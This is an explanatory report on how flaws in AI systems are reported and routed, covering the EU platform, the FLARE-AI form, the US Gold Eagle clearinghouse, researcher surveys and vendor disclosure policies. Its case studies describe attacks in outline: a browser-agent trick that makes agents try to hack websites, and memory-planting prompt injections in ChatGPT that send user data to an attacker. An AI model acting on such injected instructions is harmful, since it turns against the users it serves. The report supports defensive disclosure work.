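The EU built the system despite the experts' objections. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, its platform for these reports opened on September 11, 2026, and manufacturers must still send an early warning within 24 hours. As a safeguard, the national response team that receives a report can hold it back from other countries in exceptional circumstances, and ENISA then gets only part of the information at first. ENISA also had national teams and manufacturers test the platform before launch. Three months without a known disaster would be weak evidence that the experts were wrong, because a theft might go undetected for years.

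The EU platform collects reports of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. An AI center would also hold flaws that no attacker had found, so a theft from it could do more damage per entry. Most entries, such as a report that a chatbot gives careless advice about ibuprofen, would be of little use to a thief. The main danger is working jailbreaks, which a thief could copy and paste. The center could keep only a description of each jailbreak and have the tester send the full prompt directly to each developer, but its staff could then no longer check whether the jailbreak works before alerting a dozen companies.

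Government access is a harder question, since Longpre and Appel include agencies among the recipients. The US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, started in July 2026 with the Defense Department as a member. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified at launch which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. An AI center that shares jailbreaks with governments should first get written limits on how governments use them, as the experts wanted in Europe.

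### Bad reports and the bill for sorting them

Anyone could use the form, and a language model can fill in every field with plausible inventions. The fields make some of these easy to catch. Suppose the chatbot fails at least 4% of the time, the low end of the pharmacist's interval. If the company asks the 200 questions again, the chance of seeing no failures is at most about one in 3,500. A clean result would suggest that the report was wrong or that the developer had changed the model since the test, and the recorded time of the test helps to distinguish between these explanations.

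Reading the answers takes the most time. Someone who knows about warfarin has to decide which ones are dangerous, and at a minute each, 200 answers take more than three hours. If the tester has marked the 14 bad answers, the reviewer can read those and a sample of the rest. That is manageable for one report but much less so for a thousand. Better reports don't necessarily mean less work. At least one open-source project that used to get many invented bug reports from AI tools now struggles with the number of valid ones.

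The announcement does not include a budget for the center. Developers would pay for their own bounties, and Google's $12 million suggests that a large company can afford them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also have participating developers fund the bounties at their clearinghouse. A center that relies on developers' money may find it difficult to refuse one of them a third extension. Public money would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the worry about governments and make the center depend on each year's budget.

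Some companies may not want the reports even if they are free. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A dated report with 14 reproducible failures is such a record. If a patient on warfarin later bled after taking the chatbot's advice, the patient's lawyers would want to know when the company received the report.

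A flaw report creates a record that could be used against a company in court, which gives the company a reason not to open a reporting channel. A coordination center would weaken that reason by sending the company the report anyway. Once the company had the record, its best protection in court would be to fix the flaw. That prospect might lead companies to lobby against the center. Governments could offer them something in return. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, writes that the proposal urges governments to give priority in procurement to systems that have undergone third-party evaluation.

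### Disagreements about what counts as a flaw

Any pharmacist would agree that the ibuprofen answers are wrong. Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot 200 times which country owns a disputed island, and 190 answers name the same one. The form would record a rate of 95% with a narrow interval, but it would not show whether those answers are wrong. The other country's government might file the report and call each of them a flaw.

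If the company has a relevant policy, the report's policy field settles whether the model's answer is a flaw. An answer that takes a side in a territorial dispute breaks a promise of neutrality but may be consistent with a promise to follow a particular international court. Many companies will have no rule on the subject. The broad definition of a flaw includes breaches of implicit policies, but people on opposite sides of a dispute will infer different ones. Sending the report to a dozen developers and several governments would put more pressure on everyone without clarifying whether the answer is a flaw.

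Cattell and colleagues argued in 2024 that flaws in machine learning need a specialized procedure, and proposed one with an independent panel to hear disputes. The 2025 announcement is mostly about getting reports to the right people. That suits flaws that everyone recognizes immediately, which probably include most of the urgent ones.

For the island, the center could immediately publish the report alongside each company's reply, without ruling on it. A campaign group could still flood the center with such reports to get publicity, so the staff would need a way to group 500 complaints about one island into a single entry.

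Other disputes over values have a factual part, and the form helps more with those. Suppose a tester describes the same chest pain in 400 conversations, half as a white patient and half as a Black patient. The chatbot advises an emergency visit in 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, a gap of 15 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. The company could not easily attribute the difference to chance, though it might argue that the prompts were unrealistic or that no test of this kind reflects its users.

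## FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form and routing system

Several of the people who proposed a standard flaw report in 2025 have since built one, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). On this free website, anyone can describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and produce a single report for all the organizations that should see it. The site opened as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and showed early versions of their own to 49 experts (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

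### Twelve reporting systems compared

The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the comparison leaves out OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March. In the table, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and an incident is an event that has caused harm.

| Reporting system | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields (all fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
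| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 (9–20) |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 8–9 (10–12) |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6–9 (12–15) |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 (7) |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 (23–29) |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | No | 18–20 (28–45) |
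| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | No | 15 (53) |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | No | 6 (13–19) |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty | All three, in any system | No | 9 (10) |
| AI Incident Database | All three, in any system | Yes | 7 (19) |
| AIAAIC, a public list of AI controversies | All three, in any system | No | 9 (10) |
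| OECD framework | All three, in any system | No | 7 (29) |

The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit reports to it. Nine of the 12 systems provide some route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. These figures describe policies more than practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd program are among the eight, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

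This failure to share is one of five recurring problems the researchers identify. Another is that even specialists have trouble finding the right form. Many AI researchers they talked to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Testers then have to work out what each system accepts. Google names four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty program accepts only three. The systems also classify harm in incompatible ways, so a category on one form may have no equivalent on another.

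The forms also often fail to collect information that developers need. Anthropic, for example, offers several families and versions of Claude, both on its own website and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. To fix a flaw, it needs to know which model version and product the tester used, and sometimes the country, because laws differ. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, though recipients said they need this to decide which reports to handle first. Fifth, few forms tell people what to do with illegal material.

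The researchers who compared the systems also built FLARE-AI and wrote the list of information types used in the comparison, so its strong result is unsurprising. FLARE-AI collects 22 of the types on the list, more than any of the twelve other systems. Anyone can check the field counts, but the survey can't show whether longer forms lead to faster repairs or discourage people from reporting.

### What the experts changed

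The 49 experts came from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe. They included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), and staff of CERT/CC, CISA, HackerOne and the child-safety group Thorn. Between June and August 2025, the experts commented on early versions of the form. Security researchers also used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier.

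People who receive reports wanted a lot of detail, while people who write them wanted a short form. The compromise is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Most of the optional fields appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

The early version of the form required contact details, which are now optional. The "Policy violations" field became "Potential policy violations" because the old label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. The form now asks separately about severity for individuals and for society, because academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery might look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across society.

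### One browser flaw and its recipients

Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports that the company LayerX found a flaw in AI browsers from several companies, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. These browsers can click and type on a user's behalf, and an attacker could get them to try to hack a website by convincing the model that it was playing a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem.

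Suppose a tester finds a similar trick that works in two companies' browsers, and tries it only against their own website. FLARE-AI's eight-step form opens with three yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tester answers no, yes and no, which makes this a vulnerability report. If criminals had already used the trick, it would be a security incident. The pharmacist who found a chatbot giving dangerous advice about warfarin and ibuprofen would be reporting a hazard, because nobody is attacking anything, or a real-world incident if a patient had already bled.

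Because the tester answered yes to the second question, the form asks what an attacker would need and want, questions the pharmacist would never see. The tester then names both browsers, selects the likely impacts, and describes the trick and how to reproduce it. The form displays the two companies' policies so the tester can say which rule the browser's behavior breaks.

The form requires six items, which are the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description of the flaw, its impact and the time. According to the paper, FLARE-AI protects the identifier with a one-way hash, a code that nobody can directly turn back into a name. A company that has the tester's email address on file might still identify the tester by computing the code from that address and checking whether it matches, depending on how FLARE-AI generates it.

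The form produces a file that other software can read, because each piece of information has a standard label. FLARE-AI can convert it into the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and other recipients use. In the last step, the tester downloads the file and chooses who should get it. The software preselects likely recipients, matching developers to the systems named and coordinators to the type of flaw. Here it should suggest both browser companies and CERT/CC. The tester could add AVID and the AI Incident Database. FLARE-AI is designed so that databases get only the public information, while developers get the full technical details.

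CERT/CC would receive the report through VINCE, its web platform for handling cases. Carnegie Mellon University says experts from CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, a new report is "pending" until the center accepts it. It then becomes "open" and gets a tracking number.

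CERT/CC is probably the most valuable recipient for this flaw. FLARE-AI selects developers based on the systems the tester names, and the tester tried only two browsers. CERT/CC can look for the same weakness in other products, including ones whose makers the tester has never heard of. The form mainly saves the tester time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

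The pharmacist would benefit less. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but its recipients apply their own rules. CERT/CC's form is only for vulnerabilities, so it would probably decline a report about ibuprofen. The report could still go to the chatbot's developer and to AVID, which accepts hazards. But if the developer treats bad medical answers as ordinary feedback, a well-organized report might not get more attention than a thumbs-down rating.

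FLARE-AI also records when the tester plans to publish, but it doesn't set or negotiate the date. In the 2025 proposal, a coordination center would have done that for sensitive flaws. The browser tester might find that CERT/CC publishes after 45 days while one of the companies wants 90. CERT/CC can manage such disagreements in the cases it accepts, but otherwise the tester has to settle them with each company.

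### A report that names the broken rule

The paper includes a sample report about a method for extracting part of an OpenAI production model by sending it carefully chosen requests. The reporter gives an email address, rates the severity as high, and plans to publish within 30 days. In the field for potential policy violations, the reporter writes that the attack "potentially violates terms of service regarding reverse engineering."

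An honest tester who fills in that field tells the company, under their own name, that the test may have broken its rules, and the company can close the tester's account. The new label makes this sound less like a confession, but the company learns the same thing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting infrastructure doesn't settle liability and that safe harbors remain essential. FLARE-AI could reduce the problem by telling testers, before they decide where to send the report, which recipients have a safe harbor and whether it covers their kind of flaw.

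The sample also shows a weakness in automatic routing. Its description concerns two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. The software uses that field to choose developers. The mistake wouldn't matter much here because all three models are OpenAI's, but a tester who selected another company's product by mistake could send that company the details of an unfixed flaw.

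Unusual flaws may also be hard to route. Testers can describe them in free text, which is better than a form with only fixed categories. But the software sorts reports by tags, and its flaw categories draw on OWASP's widely used lists of AI security problems. A new kind of flaw might get a poor tag and go to people who don't know what to do with it. Because the code is open source, others can add categories, but they probably won't until enough people have recognized the flaw.

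### Reports about child sexual abuse material

Attaching child sexual abuse material to a report can be a crime regardless of motive, so a reporting form has to warn people before they do it. Only one of the 12 systems in the comparison, the AI Incident Database, is listed as giving guidance on this. Google's bounty program sends researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

The first step of the FLARE-AI form includes a question about whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes, the site stops the ordinary report and lists the authorities to contact, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The experts worried that people might miss this question or describe the problem differently, so the guidance also appears when someone selects "sexualization", "harms to children" or "human rights" as an impact.

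Some child-safety experts had recommended two reports. The authorities would get the prompts and images, while FLARE-AI would get a version without sensitive material, perhaps only the model's name and a note that someone had flagged a risk. The paper instead describes blocking these reports entirely. That is safer for the website and its users, but the developer may not learn from FLARE-AI that its model produces the images and would have to rely on the authorities to pass on the warning. The two-report approach seems better if the second report contains no free text, because the developer could start its own checks without receiving anything illegal.

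The opening question also covers only abuse images of children. In Britain, some intimate images of adults made without their consent are illegal too. Someone reporting that an image generator undresses strangers could answer no to all three questions, or yes only to the second, and still reach the file upload page. A broader warning next to the upload button would help.

### What the demonstration delivers

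The paper describes a system that can send one report to dozens of organizations. But Zhu and colleagues wrote on July 1 that at launch the public site delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, the site produces a list and a file to download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped with the design, but that doesn't mean they receive the reports.

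A tester who selects ten companies on the final page may wrongly believe that all ten now know about the flaw, and may start counting the days until publication from then. Until the routing is complete, the safest course is to download the report and send it to each company directly.

Several parts are already useful. The site lists 15 places to report flaws and explains when to use each, which helps testers find the right one. The form works, and even a report that the tester has to email will be better organized than most. The site also connects to VINCE.

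Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues left its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work, and no usage figures appear to have been published since launch. The sessions with security researchers identified confusing terms and missing options. They couldn't show whether people who would otherwise not report flaws will now do so, because the participants were already experienced at reporting them.

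If the site becomes popular, it will create work for the recipients. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such projects can face a flood of reports, many of them not serious. A tester can save time by sending one report to ten organizations, but ten teams then have to read it. Security researchers had suggested software that recognizes near-duplicates, but FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports to compare them with.

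By default, the site deliberately creates reports without saving them on a server, to avoid the risk of theft that a central archive would bring. As a result, FLARE-AI can't reveal repeated complaints about one chatbot, which the center proposed in 2025 could have done. Knight compares the site to Downdetector, which compiles users' reports of internet outages, but CERT/CC, the databases or the developers would have to count FLARE-AI's reports, and each would see only the ones it received.

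### Gold Eagle's AI finds the bugs

Two weeks after FLARE-AI's launch, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in June. The order called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", where "AI" refers to the tools that find the vulnerabilities. It is not a place to report dangerous chatbots.

The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses AI to find, rank and help patch cybersecurity vulnerabilities in the country's software and networks. The law firm Steptoe says the order aims to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, check the results and distribute patches. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, calls the subject "AI-derived cybersecurity vulnerability information". None of these descriptions mentions bias, dangerous advice or other harmful behavior by AI systems.

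AI products are software, so ordinary security bugs in them should qualify. The browser trick might too, since it turns a program against other websites. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text probably wouldn't, and the pharmacist's report almost certainly wouldn't. The boundary is still uncertain because the government had issued no guidance on how to take part as of July 29, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

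Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI both connect to VINCE, but law firms disagree about how Gold Eagle connects. K&L Gates says Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE for coordinated disclosure. Steptoe says people report through VINCE, which refers the vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places the Gold Eagle clearinghouse inside VINCE. If Steptoe is right, a tester who reports a browser flaw to CERT/CC might also be giving it to a program run by the Treasury with the Pentagon's support.

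The arrangement may have changed again since. According to a notice on CERT/CC's website, CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and to require it for all vulnerability reports to the agency after November 17. The older VINCE would stay open for reports to CERT/CC. Under that plan, a FLARE-AI report sent through the older VINCE would reach CERT/CC but wouldn't count as a report to CISA.

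The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may give organizations that share information with Gold Eagle some legal protection, including from liability. K&L Gates warned that the protection has conditions, that a report sent through a university's platform might not meet them, and that the law's authorization ran only through September 30, 2026. People who find the vulnerabilities still depend mainly on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

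In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts call the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but say the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organizations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. The same concern applies to FLARE-AI, since a report helps only if someone at the receiving company has the time and authority to act on it.

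A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would cover the AI flaws that Gold Eagle leaves out. Knight reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, and the project's leaders say it would give developers a reason to fix flaws and let users compare the safety of AI systems. Comparisons would need care, because a popular chatbot will attract more reports than an obscure one even if the popular one is safer. But the database would let people see repeated complaints about the same flaw, which FLARE-AI can't do without storing reports.

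## Whether friction suppresses reports, and which flaws go missing

The people who built FLARE-AI and those who wrote the 2024 letter believe that many flaws never reach anyone who could fix them. That belief combines separate claims. One is deterrence, meaning that fear of a ban or lawsuit stops people from testing or from telling anyone what they found. Another is refusal, meaning that companies reject reports or pass them to the wrong staff. There is also a suspicion that unfamiliar types of flaws, those that fit no category in a reporting program, fare worst.

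Fear of legal action may deter testers from reporting flaws, companies may refuse reports, and new kinds of flaws may not fit any reporting category. Any of these problems could occur without the others. For example, a company with an excellent safe harbor might still turn away half its reports or have no category for a new kind of flaw. The evidence is fairly good on refusal, mostly indirect on deterrence, and thin on unfamiliar flaws.

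### What AI testers said in 2024

The most direct evidence on deterrence among AI testers comes from informal conversations. In 2024, Longpre and coauthors listed themes from conversations among themselves and with colleagues who evaluate AI models. They reported that many researchers try a kind of test only after someone else has, and then stay close to what that person did. Some choose a milder subject than they otherwise might, such as text instead of more provocative images. Others aren't sure whether they may publish, so they share their findings with a few close contacts, which delays public disclosure.

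If this is right, fear changes which tests people run as well as how many. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot is rude, instead of whether it will produce sexual images, still publishes a paper, so counting papers would not reveal the change.

The authors warned that their sample was skewed toward people who had chosen to do safety research. It left out those who had decided against it, couldn't get access, or had given up because of the legal uncertainty. The claim is about those people, so the conversations may understate deterrence. But the authors were also collecting problems to support a proposal, which could have had the opposite effect, because a colleague who had tested models for years without trouble would have had less to contribute. The themes show that some testers hold back, but the authors didn't say how many.

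Published findings can also be incomplete. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that some AI researchers were told to redact parts of their work.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI testers about this in 2025 or 2026. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) is the closest survey, but it covered ordinary chatbot users. Of these, 114 (13.7%) had once deliberately tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and another 117 (14.0%) had done so several times. Their reasons included curiosity about the limits, entertainment and wanting the information. The big AI companies' usage policies generally forbid this but don't stop casual probing. However, a casual user has less to lose than an academic tester and little reason to report anything.

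### Surveys of security researchers

Security researchers have faced legal risk for longer than AI testers, and several surveys have covered them. In September 2015 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later backed a copyright exemption for AI testers, brought together companies, researchers and civil-society groups to study disclosure. One of the working groups surveyed 414 security researchers, about half in the United States.

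NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* found that 60% of the researchers surveyed named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Still, 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, while 4% typically went straight to the public and 4% typically told nobody. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might push researchers away from their usual practice. Poor communication seems to have been a bigger problem. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a vulnerability because the vendor missed a deadline.

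The 4% figure is probably too low. The working group publicized the survey through the press, social media and personal networks, and expected most respondents to have dealt with disclosure before. Someone who finds a bug and doesn't report it is less likely to answer a survey about disclosure.

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, asked vulnerability researchers more directly whether legal concerns had kept them from doing research. They invited 1,369 people who had posted to vulnerability mailing lists and received 110 usable responses (8%). To avoid leading respondents, they asked about legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for dropping a target, such as a lack of computing resources. Over 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them decide not to study something, though legal risk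 did not drive the decision for most. People were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the other four. Of all respondents, 22% had received a legal threat and two people had been sued.

In the written comments, more than 15 people said they had abandoned targets. One had destroyed their notes, and another had "sat on a vuln for a decade". Others had disclosed their findings anonymously, in one case by giving the data to a journalist, so fear changed how those findings came out but did not suppress them.

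The percentages are less reliable than they look. About a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Perhaps they routinely avoided certain companies and didn't think of that as fear. Whatever the reason, a slightly different question could have changed the 38% figure considerably.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran an experiment in which four security researchers, two academics and two independents, asked 75 companies for permission to test a product such as a printer or a drone. Three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of whom feared that companies would retaliate. The team excluded companies that might never have received the request and exchanges that the team itself cut off. Of the remaining companies, 13 of 33 gave the academics permission and two of 20 gave it to the independents.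 Most companies didn't answer the independents.

With only two people in each group, personal reputation could explain part of the gap. But the gap is consistent with the worry that a tester without an institution, like the Hausa translator, would get less cooperation than a professor with the same finding. It also makes asking first poor advice for the people who most need permission.

The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covers 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. In it, 44% said fear of threats had affected their work. That includes threats from criminals, some of them violent, so the share affected by fear of legal threats alone must be smaller. About half had received a legal threat, more than double the rate in the 2017 survey. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference, since the 2026 announcement asked about threats while the 2017 invitation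 mentioned only the "challenges" of vulnerability research.

Of the people who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. Those who did retract or change it often had no lawyer to advise them or worked for an employer who wouldn't fight. One researcher now submits nothing under their own name. Doe and Whittaker also heard from a journalist who had never been threatened by criminals but still avoided writing about certain groups, and a count of threats would not include that person.

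In all of these surveys, a sizable minority of security researchers changed their plans because they feared legal trouble, while most carried on. The findings don't transfer neatly to AI, because AI testers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued, and none of the surveys covered account loss.

### When X cut off its researchers

Research on the social network X is a closer comparison, because researchers there lost their access. In February 2023 the company, then called Twitter, announced that it would end the free academic access that had given researchers about 10 million posts a month. The paid replacement cost between $100 and $42,000 a month. In July, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform.

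In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academics and civil-society researchers. Dang (2023), in *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, reports that 30 of their projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to other platforms and 47 were continuing. Of the 167 respondents, 104 mentioned possible legal action over their findings or use of data as a worry.

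According to Dang, most respondents gave changes in data access as their reason for canceling or pausing projects, but Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action* says most researchers cited fear of lawsuits. The confusion may have arisen because the canceled, stalled and relocated projects also add up to 104. A judge later dismissed X's lawsuit, finding that the company had sued to punish the group for its criticism.

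The lawsuit worried many people, but the work stopped mostly because researchers lost access to the data. If AI testers behave similarly, a promise to keep accounts open would save more research than a promise not to sue. But the comparison is limited because X priced out nearly all academics at once, while AI companies sell access cheaply to almost anyone and close accounts one at a time. The survey shows what happens to projects after researchers lose access, but not how many AI testers lose theirs.

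It is also one of the few attempts to count suppression and diversion separately. Of the 104 disrupted projects, about a quarter had moved to another platform and a little more than a quarter were dead. Almost half were in limbo, and some of those may have restarted later.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

Refusal is easier to study than deterrence because companies publish their rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They drew the vendors from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and excluded businesses that had only put a chatbot on their website. They searched for each vendor's reporting channel on the main bounty platforms, on the web and in security.txt files, the standard place for websites to list security contacts, and then checked the vendor's own site.

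They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The share without a channel varied by type of company, from 8% of those that provide models to 68% of those selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. A person who finds a flaw in a popular chatbot will therefore usually have somewhere to report it.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. The company behind the coding tool Cursor had such a policy and had patched a flaw in which hidden instructions made its agent run an attacker's code. But a tester deciding whether to spend a week on a report can't know in advance whether such a company will help.

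Companies whose policies don't mention AI also protect testers less. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in only 18% of these policies, compared with 67% of those that mentioned AI. A tester who is unsure whether a flaw is in scope is therefore often also unsure whether the company might sue.

Among the policies that do discuss AI, the answer depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
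|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small. Only 11 policies took any position on jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues give slightly different percentages for some of these flaws in different passages, so the counts are more reliable.

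Companies readily accept a flaw when they can describe it as a security failure with a known outcome, whatever the technique, but they disagree about flaws in what a model writes. The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) and that the behavior was expected (seven). Five said that such problems couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google said it rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be infeasible.

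Some of this is reasonable, because bounty programs pay for bugs that somebody can fix, and paying for every hallucination would soon become too expensive and burdensome. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered another way to report AI problems, such as a form or a separate email address, but without a reward. The study can't show what happens to these reports. It also covers policies only up to August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its program for cyber jailbreaks, so the largest companies probably accept somewhat more now.

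### Recorded harms and accepted reports

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved companies from their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the vendors treated such problems as in scope for vulnerability reports. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those about misinformation, yet its policy at the time put such issues "strictly out of scope".

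The two numbers differ, but they measure different things. The database relies on journalists and the public, so it overrepresents incidents that make the news, and a quietly repaired data leak may never appear in it. An incident may also involve customer misuse that no flaw report would have prevented. Companies have other ways to learn about bad content, including their own monitoring.

Someone noticed and wrote up each of these harms, and the reports ended up in a public database instead of the company's queue. The comparison shows that vendors' formal programs miss much of what goes wrong, but it does not show that the information is lost.

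The table above also shows nothing about unfamiliar flaws. It lists flaws that companies already recognize but don't want reported, such as hallucinations, which some exclude by name. Flaws that the people who wrote the policy never thought of are a different problem.

### Flaws that no list names

Four vendors, including Hugging Face, said their lists of AI flaws were not exhaustive or otherwise invited reports of new kinds. Five others accepted only well-known attack types and did not mention new ones. Such a list gives staff grounds to reject an unfamiliar report before they have worked out whether it matters. The usual reasons for exclusion also count more heavily against a new kind of flaw, because nobody has yet agreed on its impact or how to measure it.

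Nine policies out of 264 can't show how common either attitude is. The history of the policies gives a better idea of how long vendors take to list a new type of flaw. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Piao and colleagues found no vendor that explicitly accepted reports of it before Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Prompt injection took less time, as the software company Asana mentioned it in 2020, about a year after researchers showed that inserted text could manipulate a model's output. Most vendors that cover it followed after ChatGPT made the problem well known.

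A late entry on the list doesn't prove that anyone turned a report away in the meantime, because companies may have handled extraction under their general security rules. But reports of new flaws did sometimes have little effect. Piao and colleagues mention a research team that told several companies their commercial language systems could be misled by text changes that human readers couldn't see. The team got little response, and most of the model providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

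### A ChatGPT memory flaw, reported twice

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had a similar experience with OpenAI in 2024. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps notes about a user between conversations. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) reports that Rehberger found an attacker could store false information and malicious instructions there. The user might not notice, and the planted notes would affect later conversations.

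Rehberger reported this privately to OpenAI. According to Futurism, the company closed the ticket and called the problem a "Model Safety Issue" instead of a security issue.

The label is odd, because the flaw fits the ordinary definition of a vulnerability. It let someone else change the user's stored data without permission, which is a failure of integrity. But it also resembled a hallucination, which was out of scope, and perhaps the staff classified it that way because the chatbot had stored false information.

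Rehberger came back with a full demonstration in which the planted instructions made ChatGPT send the user's data to an outside server. This time OpenAI issued a patch that stopped the data from leaving, which fixed the part that looked like classic data theft. The less familiar flaw remained, at least when Futurism described the case, because a website or document could still plant memories.

The second report succeeded because Rehberger could turn a new kind of flaw into a familiar one. That takes skill and time, and it isn't possible for every flaw. The pharmacist whose chatbot recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin, for example, can't use that flaw to demonstrate theft.

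A few months later, the security company Tenable had trouble finding anyone at OpenAI to tell about a flaw in ChatGPT's search feature that could be used to plant and extract memories. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* begins on December 23, 2024, when the company asked OpenAI for a security contact and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. On December 30 OpenAI asked for the technical details of the support ticket, and Tenable had to explain that this was a security issue and that it still needed a contact. The holidays may explain some of the delay. A reporting channel did exist, so the problem was more one of routing than of refusal. Tenable's advisory listed no fix.

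Both flaws became public because professionals who were used to dealing with vendors and had somewhere to publish disclosed them under their own names. A hobbyist who got the same first reply as Rehberger might well have accepted that the matter was closed, and nobody would have written an article about it.

### Where findings go instead

The best argument that friction doesn't suppress reports is the number of published jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are among the most studied flaws in the field, though they ought to be scarce if the rules kept researchers away, because jailbreaking clearly violates the terms of service. The 2024 safe harbor proposal itself cited many outside studies that had broken the safeguards of released models, to show how useful such work was.

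However, a successful jailbreak can also earn its finder a paper, a bounty or a large audience. Published research clusters around a few such subjects. In the security papers that Piao and colleagues examined, adversarial attacks and instruction tuning made up more than 64% of recent work on AI, and attacks that extract or reconstruct a model's contents made up about another quarter. The range is narrow partly because the papers came from four security conferences, and studies of bias usually appear elsewhere. Still, many papers about one kind of flaw are weak evidence that people are free to report the others.

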